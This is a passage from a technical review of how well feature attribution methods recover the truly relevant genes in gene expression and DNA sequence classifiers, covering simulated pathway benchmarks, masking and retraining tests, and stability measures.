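Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models*, adapted a model that computer scientists use to describe documents as mixtures of topics. A tissue sample takes the place of a document, a pathway (a group of genes that work together) takes the place of a topic, and a sequencing read takes the place of a word. The model relies on the Dirichlet distribution, which produces random proportions that add up to one. It generates the data in three steps:

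1. For each pathway $p$, draw the proportions $\beta_p$ in which its reads fall on its genes. All samples share these proportions.
2. For each sample $s$, draw the proportions $\theta_s$ in which its reads come from the pathways. These depend on the class of the sample. Each class over-expresses 37 pathways, which have a Dirichlet parameter of 8, while all other pathways have a parameter of 2.
3. For each read, pick a pathway with probabilities $\theta_s$, and then a gene from that pathway with probabilities $\beta_p$.

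On average, an over-expressed pathway therefore produces four times as many reads as an ordinary one, though the number varies from sample to sample. Genes in the same pathway rise and fall together because they all depend on the same entry of $\theta_s$.

The simulated datasets have 9,900 samples, 15,000 genes and 33 classes, one for each tumour type in The Cancer Genome Atlas. In one dataset, the classes over-express separate sets of pathways, and each class has about 370 right genes, or 2.5% of the total. In the other, each of the 3,000 pathways is a random set of genes, so the pathways overlap, and a gene belongs to two of them on average.

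Bontonou and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron on 60% of the samples. They computed integrated gradients, with a baseline of zeros, for the test samples that the models classified correctly. For a class with k right genes, recovery is the share of those genes that appear among the k top-scoring genes.

| | Separate pathways | Overlapping pathways |
|---|---|---|
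| Accuracy, logistic regression | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Accuracy, multilayer perceptron | 99.5% | 100% |
| Recovery, logistic regression | 72% | 43% |
| Recovery, multilayer perceptron | 76% | 45% |
| Recovery after spreading scores, logistic regression | 100% | 96% |
| Recovery after spreading scores, multilayer perceptron | 100% | 100% |

A random list would recover about 2.5% of the right genes, so even 43% is far better than chance. But near-perfect accuracy is not evidence that a list is correct, because the models were slightly more accurate on the overlapping pathways, where more than half of the genes in their lists were wrong.

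The attribution method probably did not cause most of the missing genes, because recovery was no better for the logistic regression, where the scores simply follow the weights, than for the neural network. More likely, the models did not need all the right genes. With separate pathways, removing the 142 highest-scoring genes was enough to spoil the logistic regression's predictions, although each class has about 370 right genes. A right gene also scores close to zero in any sample where its level is average.

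Overlap between pathways weakens each gene's signal. Suppose a gene belongs to one over-expressed pathway and one ordinary pathway and takes the same share of reads in both. Its expected level is then $(8+2)/(2+2)=2.5$ times normal instead of 4 times. Combining thousands of these weak signals still gives an almost perfect classifier, but noise can more easily push a single gene down the ranking.

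### Spreading scores over co-expressed genes

The last two rows of the table show what happened when Bontonou and colleagues spread each gene's score over the genes that correlate with it. They built a graph that links genes with a positive correlation above a threshold, stored the links in a matrix $A$, and calculated

$$\phi^{\text{spread}}=\hat D^{-1/2}\hat A\,\hat D^{-1/2}\phi,\qquad \hat A=A+I,$$

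where $I$ links each gene to itself and the diagonal matrix $\hat D$ holds the sum of each gene's links. If ten genes are all linked to each other with equal strength and to nothing else, this formula gives each of them the average score of the ten.

Suppose the network uses only three of the ten genes in an over-expressed pathway. Those three score 1 each and the other seven score 0. After spreading, all ten score 0.3. Suppose also that one gene in an ordinary pathway scores 1 by accident. Spreading lowers its score to 0.1, because its nine neighbours score 0. All ten right genes now rank above the wrong one, including the seven that the network did not use.

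This remedy looks better in the simulation than it would in real tissue. Every gene in an over-expressed pathway counts as right, so giving credit to a right gene's neighbours is usually correct by definition. Almost all co-expression in the simulation also comes from the pathways and the classes that activate them. In a tumour, genes can correlate because they are active in the same immune cells or because of how a laboratory handled the tissue, and spreading credit would then give credit to irrelevant genes. Spreading credit also makes the scores less faithful to the network, as using conditional Shapley values does.

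### Planted outcomes and the case for ensembles

Another approach is to keep real expression values and simulate only the outcome. Chen and colleagues did this with linear models in the leukaemia experiment described above. Janizek (2022) tested more kinds of model and outcome in *Understanding Biomedical Machine Learning Models*, while developing EXPRESS, a procedure for explaining models of gene expression.

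The benchmark consists of 240 datasets with 100 features each. Some have 1,000 samples of independent, normally distributed features. Others also have 1,000 samples but include ten groups of five features that are almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. The rest use the measured expression of randomly chosen genes in 223 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Janizek then picked a few features at random and calculated the outcome from them with one of four formulas:

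- a weighted sum of ten features
- a sum of features with negative values set to zero
- a sum of products of two features
- a count of the pairs in which one feature is positive and the other negative

To score a ranking, Janizek counted how many true features had appeared by each position in the list. The score is the area under the curve of these counts, rescaled so that a random order scores 0 and a perfect order scores 1. The benchmark compared rankings from five methods: correlation with the outcome, elastic net coefficients, a support vector machine that discards features one by one, and Shapley values for neural networks and for gradient-boosted trees. These Shapley values measure how much each feature reduces the prediction error over a whole dataset.

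All five rankings were perfect when the outcome was a weighted sum of independent features. When the outcome was a sum of products, Shapley values for neural networks found more true features than the elastic net, for both independent and grouped features. Boosted trees had the same advantage for the pair-counting formula. With real leukaemia expression, though, every method tended to do poorly, and results varied widely between datasets. Janizek attributes the decline to stronger correlation. But the leukaemia datasets also have less than a quarter as many samples as the others, so correlation may explain only part of the decline.

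Janizek tested whether accuracy is a good way to choose which model to explain, by training 20 models of each of three types on bootstrap samples, which are drawn from the original data with replacement. Across all 60 models, lower test error went with better recovery of the right genes (correlations of −0.77 and −0.82 in two datasets). Within each type the relationship disappeared. For neural networks the correlations were 0.02 and −0.22, neither significant. With 20 models, only a correlation beyond about 0.44 in size would be significant, so the test could have missed a modest relationship. The results suggest that accuracy can help to choose between a linear model and a neural network, but is a poor guide to which of 20 similar networks has the best gene list.

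EXPRESS therefore explains an ensemble, a model whose output is the average of many models' outputs. Shapley values are linear, so the scores for an ensemble of $K$ models are the averages of the individual scores:

$$\phi_i\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_k f_k\Big)=\tfrac1K\sum_k\phi_i(f_k).$$

Averaging attributions over many models helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose a true gene has four near-copies, and each model assigns all of its attribution to one of the five. If that gene is the true one in 40% of models and each copy in 15%, a single model is wrong 60% of the time. The average over many models is 0.40 for the true gene and 0.15 for each copy, so the true gene ranks first.

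In the benchmark, ensembles of 20 models recovered more true features on average than single models, and their results varied less. The improvement appeared for elastic nets, neural networks and boosted trees, and also when Janizek explained the neural networks with DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. It persisted among models with similar test error, so better prediction does not explain it. In one set of boosted-tree experiments, the average cosine similarity between scores from different bootstrap samples (1 means the scores are proportional) was 0.77 for single models and 0.98 for ensembles.

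These results support explaining many models instead of one, but averaging their attributions does not remove the limits described earlier. Genes that carry exactly the same information still receive equal scores, and a suppressor or data artefact still receives credit if every model relies on it. The averaged scores also describe the ensemble rather than any single model, which matters when auditing a particular classifier used in a clinic.

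Janizek then explained 100 boosted-tree models that use 15,377 genes to predict how leukaemia samples respond to pairs of drugs. That is about 150 times as many features as in the benchmark, so it is hard to judge from the benchmark how many of the top genes in that study are correct.

### Larger benchmarks

Meng, Sun and colleagues used simulated data closer in scale to real data in *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*. They simulated 26,000 expression features, made 20, 100 or 500 of them causal, and linked the causal ones to the outcome through seven kinds of relationship, including linear, exponential and interacting ones. They then counted how many causal features were in the top 2% (520 features) of each ranking.

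With 5,000 samples, mean recall was below 50% for every method, including DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and the lasso. Random selection would give 2%. Recall also depended heavily on the kind of relationship, which an analyst of real data does not know.

Two methods that select features during training, EAR-FS and GRACES, performed best overall. Meng and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are more useful for interpreting and auditing models than as the main way to select genes. They also found classical methods competitive when few features matter and their effects are nearly linear. A study that uses a neural network to find genes should therefore include lasso or a similar method for comparison.

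### Regulators and the genes they control

None of these simulations distinguishes a gene that controls others from the genes it controls. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Dyngen, a program that simulates single cells from a known regulatory network. In the simulation, a core set of transcription factors (genes whose products switch other genes on or off) drives cells through development. Michiels and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how far each cell had progressed and checked whether attributions ranked the transcription factors highest.

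Standard methods tend to rank the controlled genes above their regulators. This ranking can describe the neural network accurately, because a controlled gene may predict progress better than its regulator does. The method that Michiels and colleagues propose credits regulators for their effects on the genes they control. Suppose a model's output is the level of gene 2, and raising gene 1 by one unit raises gene 2 by 0.8. If both genes are one unit above the baseline, the scores are as follows.

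| | Gene 1 (regulator) | Gene 2 (controlled gene) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 1 |
| Causal integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The causal version recovered the driving transcription factors better than all the standard methods in the comparison, but Michiels and colleagues gave it the same regulatory network that generated the data. Removing or reversing links in the network made the results worse, although adding false links did little harm. The method's scores for real tissue can be only as good as the regulatory network the analyst supplies. In this example, gene 1 receives most of the credit even though the model ignores it, and Michiels and colleagues accept that the method is not meant for debugging a model.

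### A synthetic network of 128 genes

Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) asked in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* whether attributions can show which genes control which. Their network predicts expression after one gene is changed, so it is not a classifier, but the experiment is unusually well controlled.

In the simulation, each of 128 genes has ten regulators chosen at random, and each regulator raises or lowers its target with a random strength. The underlying state $x$ of a cell changes according to

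$$dx=(Ax+b+\gamma)\,dt+\sigma\,dw,$$

where $A$ contains the regulatory links, $b$ sets the normal levels, $\gamma$ is the intervention on one gene, and $\sigma\,dw$ is random noise. The direct effect of an intervention is $A\gamma$. For the total effect, set the average change to zero. The average state is then $-A^{-1}(b+\gamma)$, which differs from the state without intervention by $-A^{-1}\gamma$. This includes effects that travel through intermediate genes. A last step converts the state into noisy read counts.

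Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated 8 million untreated cells to pretrain scGPT, a transformer for single-cell data. They combined it with STATE, a network that predicts responses to interventions, and trained the combined model on 5 million more untreated cells and about 1 million treated ones. The model takes the gene expression of untreated cells and a label for the altered gene as input.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate two sets of scores for each intervention. One set measures how much the intervention label contributed to the predicted level of every gene, and the other measures how much the altered gene's own expression in the untreated cells contributed. To judge whether the scores matched the true links, they compared the scores with 999 rewired networks in which every gene kept its number of incoming and outgoing links.

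The scores for the intervention label did about as well as the model's predicted changes in expression, which require no attribution method, but they matched the total effects slightly better. The scores for the gene's own expression identified direct targets modestly better than chance; none of the 999 rewired networks fitted these scores as well as the true network ($p=0.001$). But the scores did not show whether a target's expression would rise or fall, and they did not match the total effects. The changes observed in the simulated cells, without any model, identified the links much better than either set of scores.

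Much of the weakness probably comes from the model. Its average prediction error across all genes was 0.855, worse than the 0.606 from always predicting the average treated cell, although it did better on the 20 most affected genes. Masking the altered gene's expression and observing the output, which bypasses relevance propagation, also revealed hardly any of the true links. The model may have learned responses from the intervention label without learning how one gene's expression affects another's, in which case attributions could not recover those effects.

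To see which part of the result came from training, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the model with five copies that had entirely random weights and five in which only scGPT was pretrained. For this test they assumed that an analyst knows the links to only the six genes that respond most to each intervention, and counted how many of the direct targets among these six were in the top 20 of the ranking. This number rose during training. After 5 of 20 rounds, both sets of scores already did better than the untrained models, while the predicted changes in expression did not. The scores therefore reflected something the model had learned from data before the predictions did.

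With such partial knowledge, however, the conclusion depended on the comparison. The scores did clearly better than randomly chosen targets and scores taken from a different intervention, but not significantly better than the rewired networks. The rankings favoured genes that respond strongly to the intervention, but did not separate the direct targets from the rest. Using only the comparison with random targets, researchers would have concluded that the scores identified regulatory links when they had identified responsive genes.

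### Differences between simulated and real tissue

Each simulation defines a right gene differently, so each tests a different claim about a list of genes. In the pathway simulation of Bontonou and colleagues, the class determines gene expression. Every right gene is therefore an effect of the class rather than a cause, and the experiment tests whether attributions find associated genes. In Janizek's benchmark, the genes determine the outcome. A study of tumours usually contains genes of both kinds, causes and effects, in unknown proportions.

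Simulated regulation is also simpler than real regulation. In the network of 128 genes, effects add up linearly and every gene has exactly ten regulators. Janizek's leukaemia datasets use real measurements, so the co-expression is real, but the formula that links genes to the outcome is still invented. A method that suits that formula will do well, and there is no way to check whether a disease follows a similar one.

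The noise raises the same difficulty. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues estimated part of their noise from a real dataset, which makes the read counts more realistic but adds no differences between hospitals or in how tissue was handled. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) includes batch effects and missing reads in its synthetic cells. There, Shapley values ranked the true interactions between genes much better (correlation 0.79) than scores for single components of the model did (0.41). The paper cautions that its generator encodes its own theoretical assumptions "by design", so the agreement confirms only that the framework is internally consistent.

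Failures in simulations are easier to generalise to real data than successes. The pathway simulation is less redundant than real tumour data, in which several times as many genes had to be masked in the same kind of test before predictions suffered. If integrated gradients misses a quarter or more of the right genes in the simpler data, its gene list from real tumours is unlikely to be more complete. A recovery rate of 96% or 100% holds only for tissue in which genes are co-expressed for the reasons the simulation assumes.

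## Tests that remove or mask genes

Researchers can test whether an attribution describes the network even though nobody has a list of the correct genes for a real tumour. If it does, removing the top-ranked genes should change the prediction more than removing other genes. A network with 14,000 inputs cannot run on 13,900, so researchers either mask the chosen genes by replacing their values with reference values, or train a new network without them. Masking and retraining can lead to opposite conclusions about the same gene ranking.

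### How the tests work

A *deletion test* uses the trained network as it is:

1. Rank the genes by their scores.
2. Replace the value of the top gene with a reference value, such as its average over the training samples.
3. Run the network and record the probability it gives to the original class.
4. Mask the next gene as well, and continue until every gene is masked.
5. Plot the probability against the share of genes masked, and measure the area under the curve.

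If the ranking is faithful, the probability should fall early, so a smaller area is better. An *insertion test* starts from a fully masked sample and restores the top genes first, so a larger area is better. Some studies use a single cut-off instead of a curve. Sarpong and Commey list two such measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top genes are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top genes are kept.

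A *retraining test* removes the genes from both the training and test samples. The analyst then trains a new network from random starting weights and measures its accuracy.

These numbers are hard to interpret without a comparison. If masking 100 random genes lowers the probability as much as masking the 100 top-ranked genes, the ranking is no better than chance.

### Sufficient genes and necessary genes

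A set of genes is *sufficient* for a prediction if the network still makes that prediction when all other genes are masked. It is *necessary* if the network stops making the prediction when the set is masked. Insertion tests look for sufficient sets and deletion tests for necessary ones. To show the difference with two genes, let $A=B=1$, and let masking set a gene to 0.

| Network | Drop after masking A | Drop after masking B | Drop after masking both | Shapley value of each gene |
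|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(A,B)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\min(A,B)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(A+B)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

For $\max(A,B)$, either gene is sufficient and neither is necessary. Masking one changes nothing because the other keeps the output at 1. An analyst who masks one gene at a time would conclude that the network uses neither gene, although its output depends only on these two. For $\min(A,B)$, both genes are necessary, so masking either one lowers the output by 1. These two drops add up to 2, twice the drop from masking both genes.

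In *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) describe a network that predicts Parkinson's disease from genetic variants and brain scans. They write that the effects of changing one variant at a time add up to the total change if the network sums a separate contribution from each variant. They generally don't add up if variants interact.

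Shapley values handle $\max(A,B)$ better. Whichever gene is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each gene 0.5. But each gene gets 0.5 in all three networks in the table, so a Shapley value does not show whether the prediction would hold without that gene. Anyone designing a cheap diagnostic test would need to know this, because the test could leave out one of the two genes for $\max(A,B)$ but not for $\min(A,B)$.

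Masking genes in pairs would reveal the dependence in $\max(A,B)$. But 14,373 genes form about 103 million pairs, and masking pairs would still miss a group of ten interchangeable genes, which can be detected only by masking all ten together.

### Permutation importance among co-expressed genes

Permutation importance also changes one gene at a time, by shuffling its values among the samples. Suppose $m$ genes have identical, standardised levels, and a network predicts a continuous outcome from their average, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Shuffling one gene replaces its value with that of a random other sample. The squared difference between two random standardised values is 2 on average, and the gene has a weight of $1/m$, so the error rises by

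$$\frac{2}{m^2}.$$

| Identical genes the network averages | Error after shuffling one | Ratio to the original error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.04 |

The network relies on the same signal in all three rows, but with ten copies each gene appears almost irrelevant. The ten increases add up to only 0.2, while shuffling all ten genes together, in the same order, gives the full increase of 2. A low permutation importance is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores a gene, unless the analyst has also shuffled the genes co-expressed with it.

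High values can also mislead, because shuffling creates combinations of expression levels that do not occur, which forces the model to extrapolate. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation methods are misleading when a flexible model uses correlated features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also call unrestricted shuffling flawed and propose alternatives that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

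One alternative is to shuffle a gene only among samples that have similar levels of the genes correlated with it. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that this avoids much of the extrapolation but can greatly underestimate the importance of correlated features. If genes A and B have identical levels in every sample, shuffling A among samples with the same level of B changes nothing, and both genes score zero. Restricted shuffling estimates how much accuracy would fall if the gene were dropped and the model refitted, and a model refitted without A would use B instead. It therefore measures what a gene adds to the others, whereas unrestricted shuffling at least tests the trained network itself. The section on known biology describes how permutation importance failed in cancer survival models.

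### Masking genes in 33 cancer types

Bontonou and colleagues also ran masking tests on real tumours in the paper that introduced the pathway simulation. They trained a logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron on 9,680 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas to recognise 33 cancer types from 16,335 genes. The models reached balanced accuracies of 93.2% and 94.7%. For each correctly classified test sample, Bontonou and colleagues ranked the genes by integrated gradients and masked them by replacing each gene's value with its average, once starting from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom.

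They measured the area under the *prediction gap*, the amount by which masking lowers the probability of the true class. To convert this area into a number of genes, suppose the probability drops from 1 to 0 once a share $q$ of the genes has been masked, starting from the top. The gap is then 0 up to $q$ and 1 afterwards, so its area is $1-q$. For the logistic regression the area was about 0.95, so $q$ is about 5%, or 817 genes. When masking starts from the bottom, the area equals the share of top genes still unmasked when the probability drops. This was about 0.3%, or 49 genes.

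About 49 genes were enough for a correct prediction, but spoiling that prediction required masking about 817. The exact figures depend on rounding, since the areas with four decimals give 57 and 702. For the multilayer perceptron, the same calculation gives about 320 and 710.

These numbers are averages over samples, whose predictions may decline gradually rather than suddenly. Each sample also has its own gene ranking, so the 49 genes that suffice for one tumour may not suffice for another, and they are not a diagnostic panel. When Bontonou and colleagues used one list per cancer type, 50 to 100 genes were enough for good accuracy. A single list averaged over all samples contained less informative genes, which is a practical reason to publish a separate list for each class.

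The researchers also kept a random set of genes and masked the rest. Any 800 random genes were enough for good performance, even when the set excluded the genes with the highest attributions. The evidence for a cancer type is therefore not confined to a small group of genes.

Errors in the attributions probably explain little of the gap between 49 and 817. In a linear model, masking a gene with its average lowers the output by $w_ix_i$, which is also the gene's integrated gradients score if the baseline is the same average, so the ranking is correct by construction. A logistic regression is close to this case because it applies a softmax to linear outputs, so the gap must come mainly from redundancy among the genes. Deletion tests are also a weaker way to compare attribution methods, because a method has an advantage if its baseline matches the reference values used for masking.

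### Masked samples that no tissue could produce

Like permutation importance, deletion and insertion tests are limited because they use samples unlike real ones. Suppose the expression levels of two genes have a correlation of 0.95, and one gene is two standard deviations above its average in some tumour. The other should then be about 1.9 standard deviations above its own average, give or take 0.3. Replacing its value with the average moves it about six times that margin from the expected value, and a deletion test does this to thousands of genes at once. If the prediction then changes, masking may have removed information the prediction depended on, or the network may be responding erratically to an input unlike its training data.

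Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, build this objection into their definition of feature attribution, which requires an attribution to rest on unmodified samples from the classifier's training distribution. Shapley values meet this requirement if the analyst retrains the classifier on every subset of features, which is infeasible, but the usual approximations do not. They concede that these approximations can help show how a model behaves over its whole input space, but they think this has limited practical use.

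In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the problem can be in images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, a standard image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the useful information, and the original classifier failed largely because it had not been trained on images like them.

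Hooker and colleagues' remedy, called remove-and-retrain, is to mask the top-ranked features in every training and test image and train new networks on the masked images. The best attribution method is the one whose removals reduce accuracy most. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, although both had appeared to work without retraining. Two methods that compute scores for many noisy copies of each image did much better. One averages the squared scores, and the other takes the variance of the scores. Hooker and colleagues also tried keeping the top-ranked features and removing the rest, but this barely separated the methods.

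### What retraining measures instead

Retraining solves the problem of strange inputs, but it tests a new network instead of the original. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that a drop in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. If accuracy does not drop, the original network may have ignored those inputs, or it may have used them while the new network found substitutes. In the case of $\max(A,B)$ with identical genes, a network retrained without A would rely on B and lose no accuracy.

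Hooker and colleagues use an artificial example to support retraining, but it also shows that retraining can miss features a fitted model uses. Their data have 16 features. A hidden variable determines the label and leaves a weak trace in four of them, while all 16 contain strong shared noise. Hooker and colleagues ranked the 12 features without the trace first, as the worst possible ranking. Masking features in that order quickly damaged a fitted linear model, but with retraining, performance did not drop until all 12 were gone. They conclude that masking without retraining makes a bad ranking look good.

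But those 12 features are suppressors, which the linear model subtracts to cancel the shared noise. Masking them therefore damages the fitted model, while a retrained model can cancel the noise with the remaining features. Both results are correct, because masking tests which features the fitted model uses and retraining tests where the information in the data lies.

However, retraining does not always reveal suppressors. In the earlier example of $A-B$, retraining without B cannot restore the lost accuracy, because no other gene can be used to measure the immune cells. Haufe and colleagues object to both kinds of test because removing a suppressor lowers performance, so a method that gives it a high score appears faithful.

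Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, identify a different fault. If the analyst masks different features in each sample, the pattern of masking can reveal the class. Their example is a task in which an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method masks the object, and the new network learns to look for the hole. In information-theoretic terms,

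$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x'),$$

where $C$ is the class, $x'$ the masked sample, $M$ the pattern of masking and $I$ the information that two quantities share. The left side determines the accuracy that retraining can reach. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining values, but the other two terms cancel only if the network cannot recognise the pattern.

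The same thing could happen with tumours. If an analyst sets each tumour's own top genes to 0, breast tumours will have zeros at breast genes and lung tumours at lung genes. A new network could then use the zeros to identify the cancer type, so a good ranking would score badly. Removing one common list of genes from all samples prevents this. Rong and colleagues instead fill the gaps with noisy estimates that are hard to recognise. They also skip the retraining, which reduces computation by up to 99%. Their method is less attractive for expression data, because small networks take little computation to retrain and estimates based on co-expressed genes would restore much of the removed information.

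A better result after retraining does not necessarily mean a more faithful attribution either. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, prove this with two features that are independent coin flips, where the label equals feature 1. Suppose some models use feature 1 and others use feature 2, and the attribution correctly identifies which. Removing feature 2 leaves the label perfectly predictable, so the attribution gets a poor result for the models that use it. A rule that always selects feature 1, regardless of the model, gets the best possible result every time.

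Their experiments on images show a similar effect. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model, but it improved the remove-and-retrain result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring makes the test remove whole patches, which are harder to replace than scattered pixels. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained accuracy was 71% after removing a random half of the pixels and 28% after removing a random rectangle of the same area.

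Song and colleagues tested only images. In gene expression data, the nearest equivalent of an image patch is a group of co-expressed genes. Spreading scores over co-expressed genes, as Bontonou and colleagues did in their simulation, would probably improve the test result by causing whole groups to be removed together, even though the spread scores describe the network less accurately.

### Retraining on the best and worst genes

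In *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling*, Bontonou, Haget and colleagues applied both masking and retraining to the same tumour data, so the two tests can be compared. They ranked genes by integrated gradients and removed the same genes from every sample, so that the pattern of removal could not reveal the class. They then trained new models on up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked genes, and others on up to 1,000 of the lowest-ranked.

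| | Breast tumour or healthy tissue | Breast cancer subtype |
|---|---|---|
| Top genes that the trained multilayer perceptron needs unmasked | About 1,400 | Between 3,300 and 3,800 |
| Top genes that suffice after retraining | 10 | 500 |
| Accuracy after retraining on the lowest-ranked genes | Optimal with 100 genes | Slightly below that of equally many top genes |

The contrast between 1,400 genes and 10 arises because a retrained perceptron can put all its weight on the ten genes it receives, while the original network spread its weight over thousands of genes and still has to process all of them after masking. The choice of reference values may add to the difference. For the tumour task, Bontonou and colleagues replaced the values of masked genes with those of the average healthy sample, so each masked gene counts as evidence of healthy tissue that the remaining genes have to outweigh.

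The 1,400 genes were not necessary either, since the perceptron still recognised tumours from lower-ranked genes when all 1,400 were masked. On the same task, logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights needed about 3,600 top genes, and masking a small proportion of those disrupted it. The degree of redundancy therefore depends on the model as well as the tissue.

The result for the 100 lowest-ranked genes is the strongest evidence against the idea that a ranking separates relevant genes from irrelevant ones. Around 90% of all genes differ between the tumours and the healthy tissue, and many weak differences can add up to a strong one. If a gene's average levels in two equally common classes differ by half a standard deviation, that gene alone classifies about 60% of samples correctly. If 100 such genes vary independently within each class, the sum of their levels separates the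 classes by five standard deviations and classifies 99.4% of samples correctly. Real genes do not vary independently, so reaching that accuracy would take more genes or larger differences.

A low rank in this dataset means that the network gave the gene little weight, which is little evidence that the gene is unrelated to the tumour. Random genes gave accuracies between those of the best and the worst genes. High accuracy after retraining on a study's top 100 genes shows little about those genes in particular unless the study also reports the accuracy for 100 others.

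When only a few genes were allowed, the top-ranked ones still worked better than the rest, so the ranking does contain information. But perceptrons did better when trained on a small set of genes chosen by DESeq2, a standard statistical test for differences in expression, than on a small set chosen by their own attributions. Bontonou and colleagues suggest that a perceptron quickly reaches almost perfect accuracy during training, so it doesn't have to find the genes whose expression differs most.

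### Five methods on DNA sequence models

The tumour studies mostly test one attribution method, integrated gradients. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) compares five methods and surveys published practice. Its models predict whether a particular transcription factor binds to a stretch of DNA, using the DNA sequence rather than expression data. This task has an advantage over tumour classification because a database of experimentally supported binding sites shows the location of the *motif*, the short sequence that the protein recognises.

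Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three large pretrained networks for five transcription factors. They computed scores with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and three other methods:

- *in silico mutagenesis*, which changes one DNA letter at a time
- LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions for randomly altered inputs
- the categorical Jacobian, which measures how changes at one position affect the network's predictions at others

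The methods often disagreed about the same prediction. The highest average rank correlation between two methods was 0.373, for in silico mutagenesis and LIME, and the lowest was about zero. The methods agreed more on the top 20 positions. The closest pair, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, had a Jaccard similarity (shared positions divided by positions that either method names) of 0.494, which corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20. Studies that report only the top of a ranking may therefore find more agreement than they would across the full ranking.

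No single method was best in the deletion and insertion tests. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive motif, masking the positions ranked highest by in silico mutagenesis lowered the prediction fastest in Nucleotide Transformer v3, one of the networks. Across the five proteins, integrated gradients usually had the best deletion results in that network, but those results varied widely between sequences. For SP1 and TBP, masking the top positions hardly changed the prediction, regardless of the ranking method.

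Zhou and colleagues then found the motif-length stretch with the highest total score in each sequence and measured how much of the motif it covered. The results for Nucleotide Transformer v3 were as follows.

| Transcription factor | Why Zhou and colleagues chose it | Accuracy of the network | Typical overlap with the motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear motif | 95.0% | Median above 0.5 for every method |
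| MAX | Long, clear motif | 88.5% | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Short, variable motif | 94.1% | Medians mostly 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | Binds DNA rich in G and C | 87.2% | Close to zero |
| TBP | Binds DNA rich in A and T | 85.3% | Close to zero |

For SP1 and TBP, Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method reliably identified what drove the predictions, and they suspect that the overall composition of the DNA confounded the explanations. If a network recognises SP1 sites mainly by how much G and C the whole sequence contains, the evidence is spread over hundreds of positions. Masking 20 of them would then change the prediction little even if the attribution were perfectly faithful, and a faithful attribution would not necessarily single out the motif. The deletion results therefore cannot show whether the fault lies in the methods or in what the networks learned.

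This ambiguity also applies to gene expression, where redundancy is at least as great. The counterpart of G and C content would be a property of the whole tissue that shifts many genes at once, such as the proportion of immune cells. A classifier that relies on it could be accurate, fail every deletion test that removes only a short list of genes, and give high scores to genes with no specific role in the disease. The contrast between CTCF and SP1 also shows that success on an easy, well-known case is weak evidence of success on harder ones. For example, a method that finds the oestrogen receptor gene in breast cancer may still fail in a disease without such a strong marker.

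These numbers do not carry over to expression classifiers. The sequence models are far larger than most expression classifiers, and a DNA letter can be replaced with a neutral symbol for an unknown letter, while a gene's expression level has no such replacement. Expression data also have no equivalent of a motif's position to check each sample against. Attribution methods could agree much more in a small expression network that is close to linear. In an exactly linear model, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and interventional Shapley values all give $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$ when they share a single baseline. Their agreement would then follow from algebra and would not independently confirm the gene list.

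## Retraining the same model

Even when several attribution methods agree about one network, the genes they identify might not reappear if the network is retrained. *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown, 2018) distinguishes two things that retraining can vary, the sampling of the data and the randomness of the algorithm. A new random seed tests only the second, while a new split of the samples tests both. A new architecture is an even harder test, because attributions from two different kinds of network then have to identify the same genes.

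### Overlap corrected for chance

Two lists of the top $k$ genes share some number $r$ of them, but random lists overlap too. Each gene on the first list has a chance of $k/n$ of appearing on the second, where $n$ is the number of all genes, so the expected overlap is $k^2/n$. Two random top-100 lists from 15,000 genes share 0.67 genes on average. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, subtracts this expected overlap and rescales the result:

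$$I=\frac{r-k^2/n}{k-k^2/n}.$$

The index is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for random ones. With more than two training runs, the analyst averages it over all pairs of runs.

The correction hardly matters for short lists, but it does for long ones. Random lists of 5,000 genes out of 15,000 share a third of their genes on average, so two lists that share half get an index of only 0.25. Kuncheva also shows how measures without the correction can mislead. One, based on the Hamming distance, is the proportion of all genes that are in both lists or in neither. For top-100 lists from 15,000 genes, the measures compare as follows.

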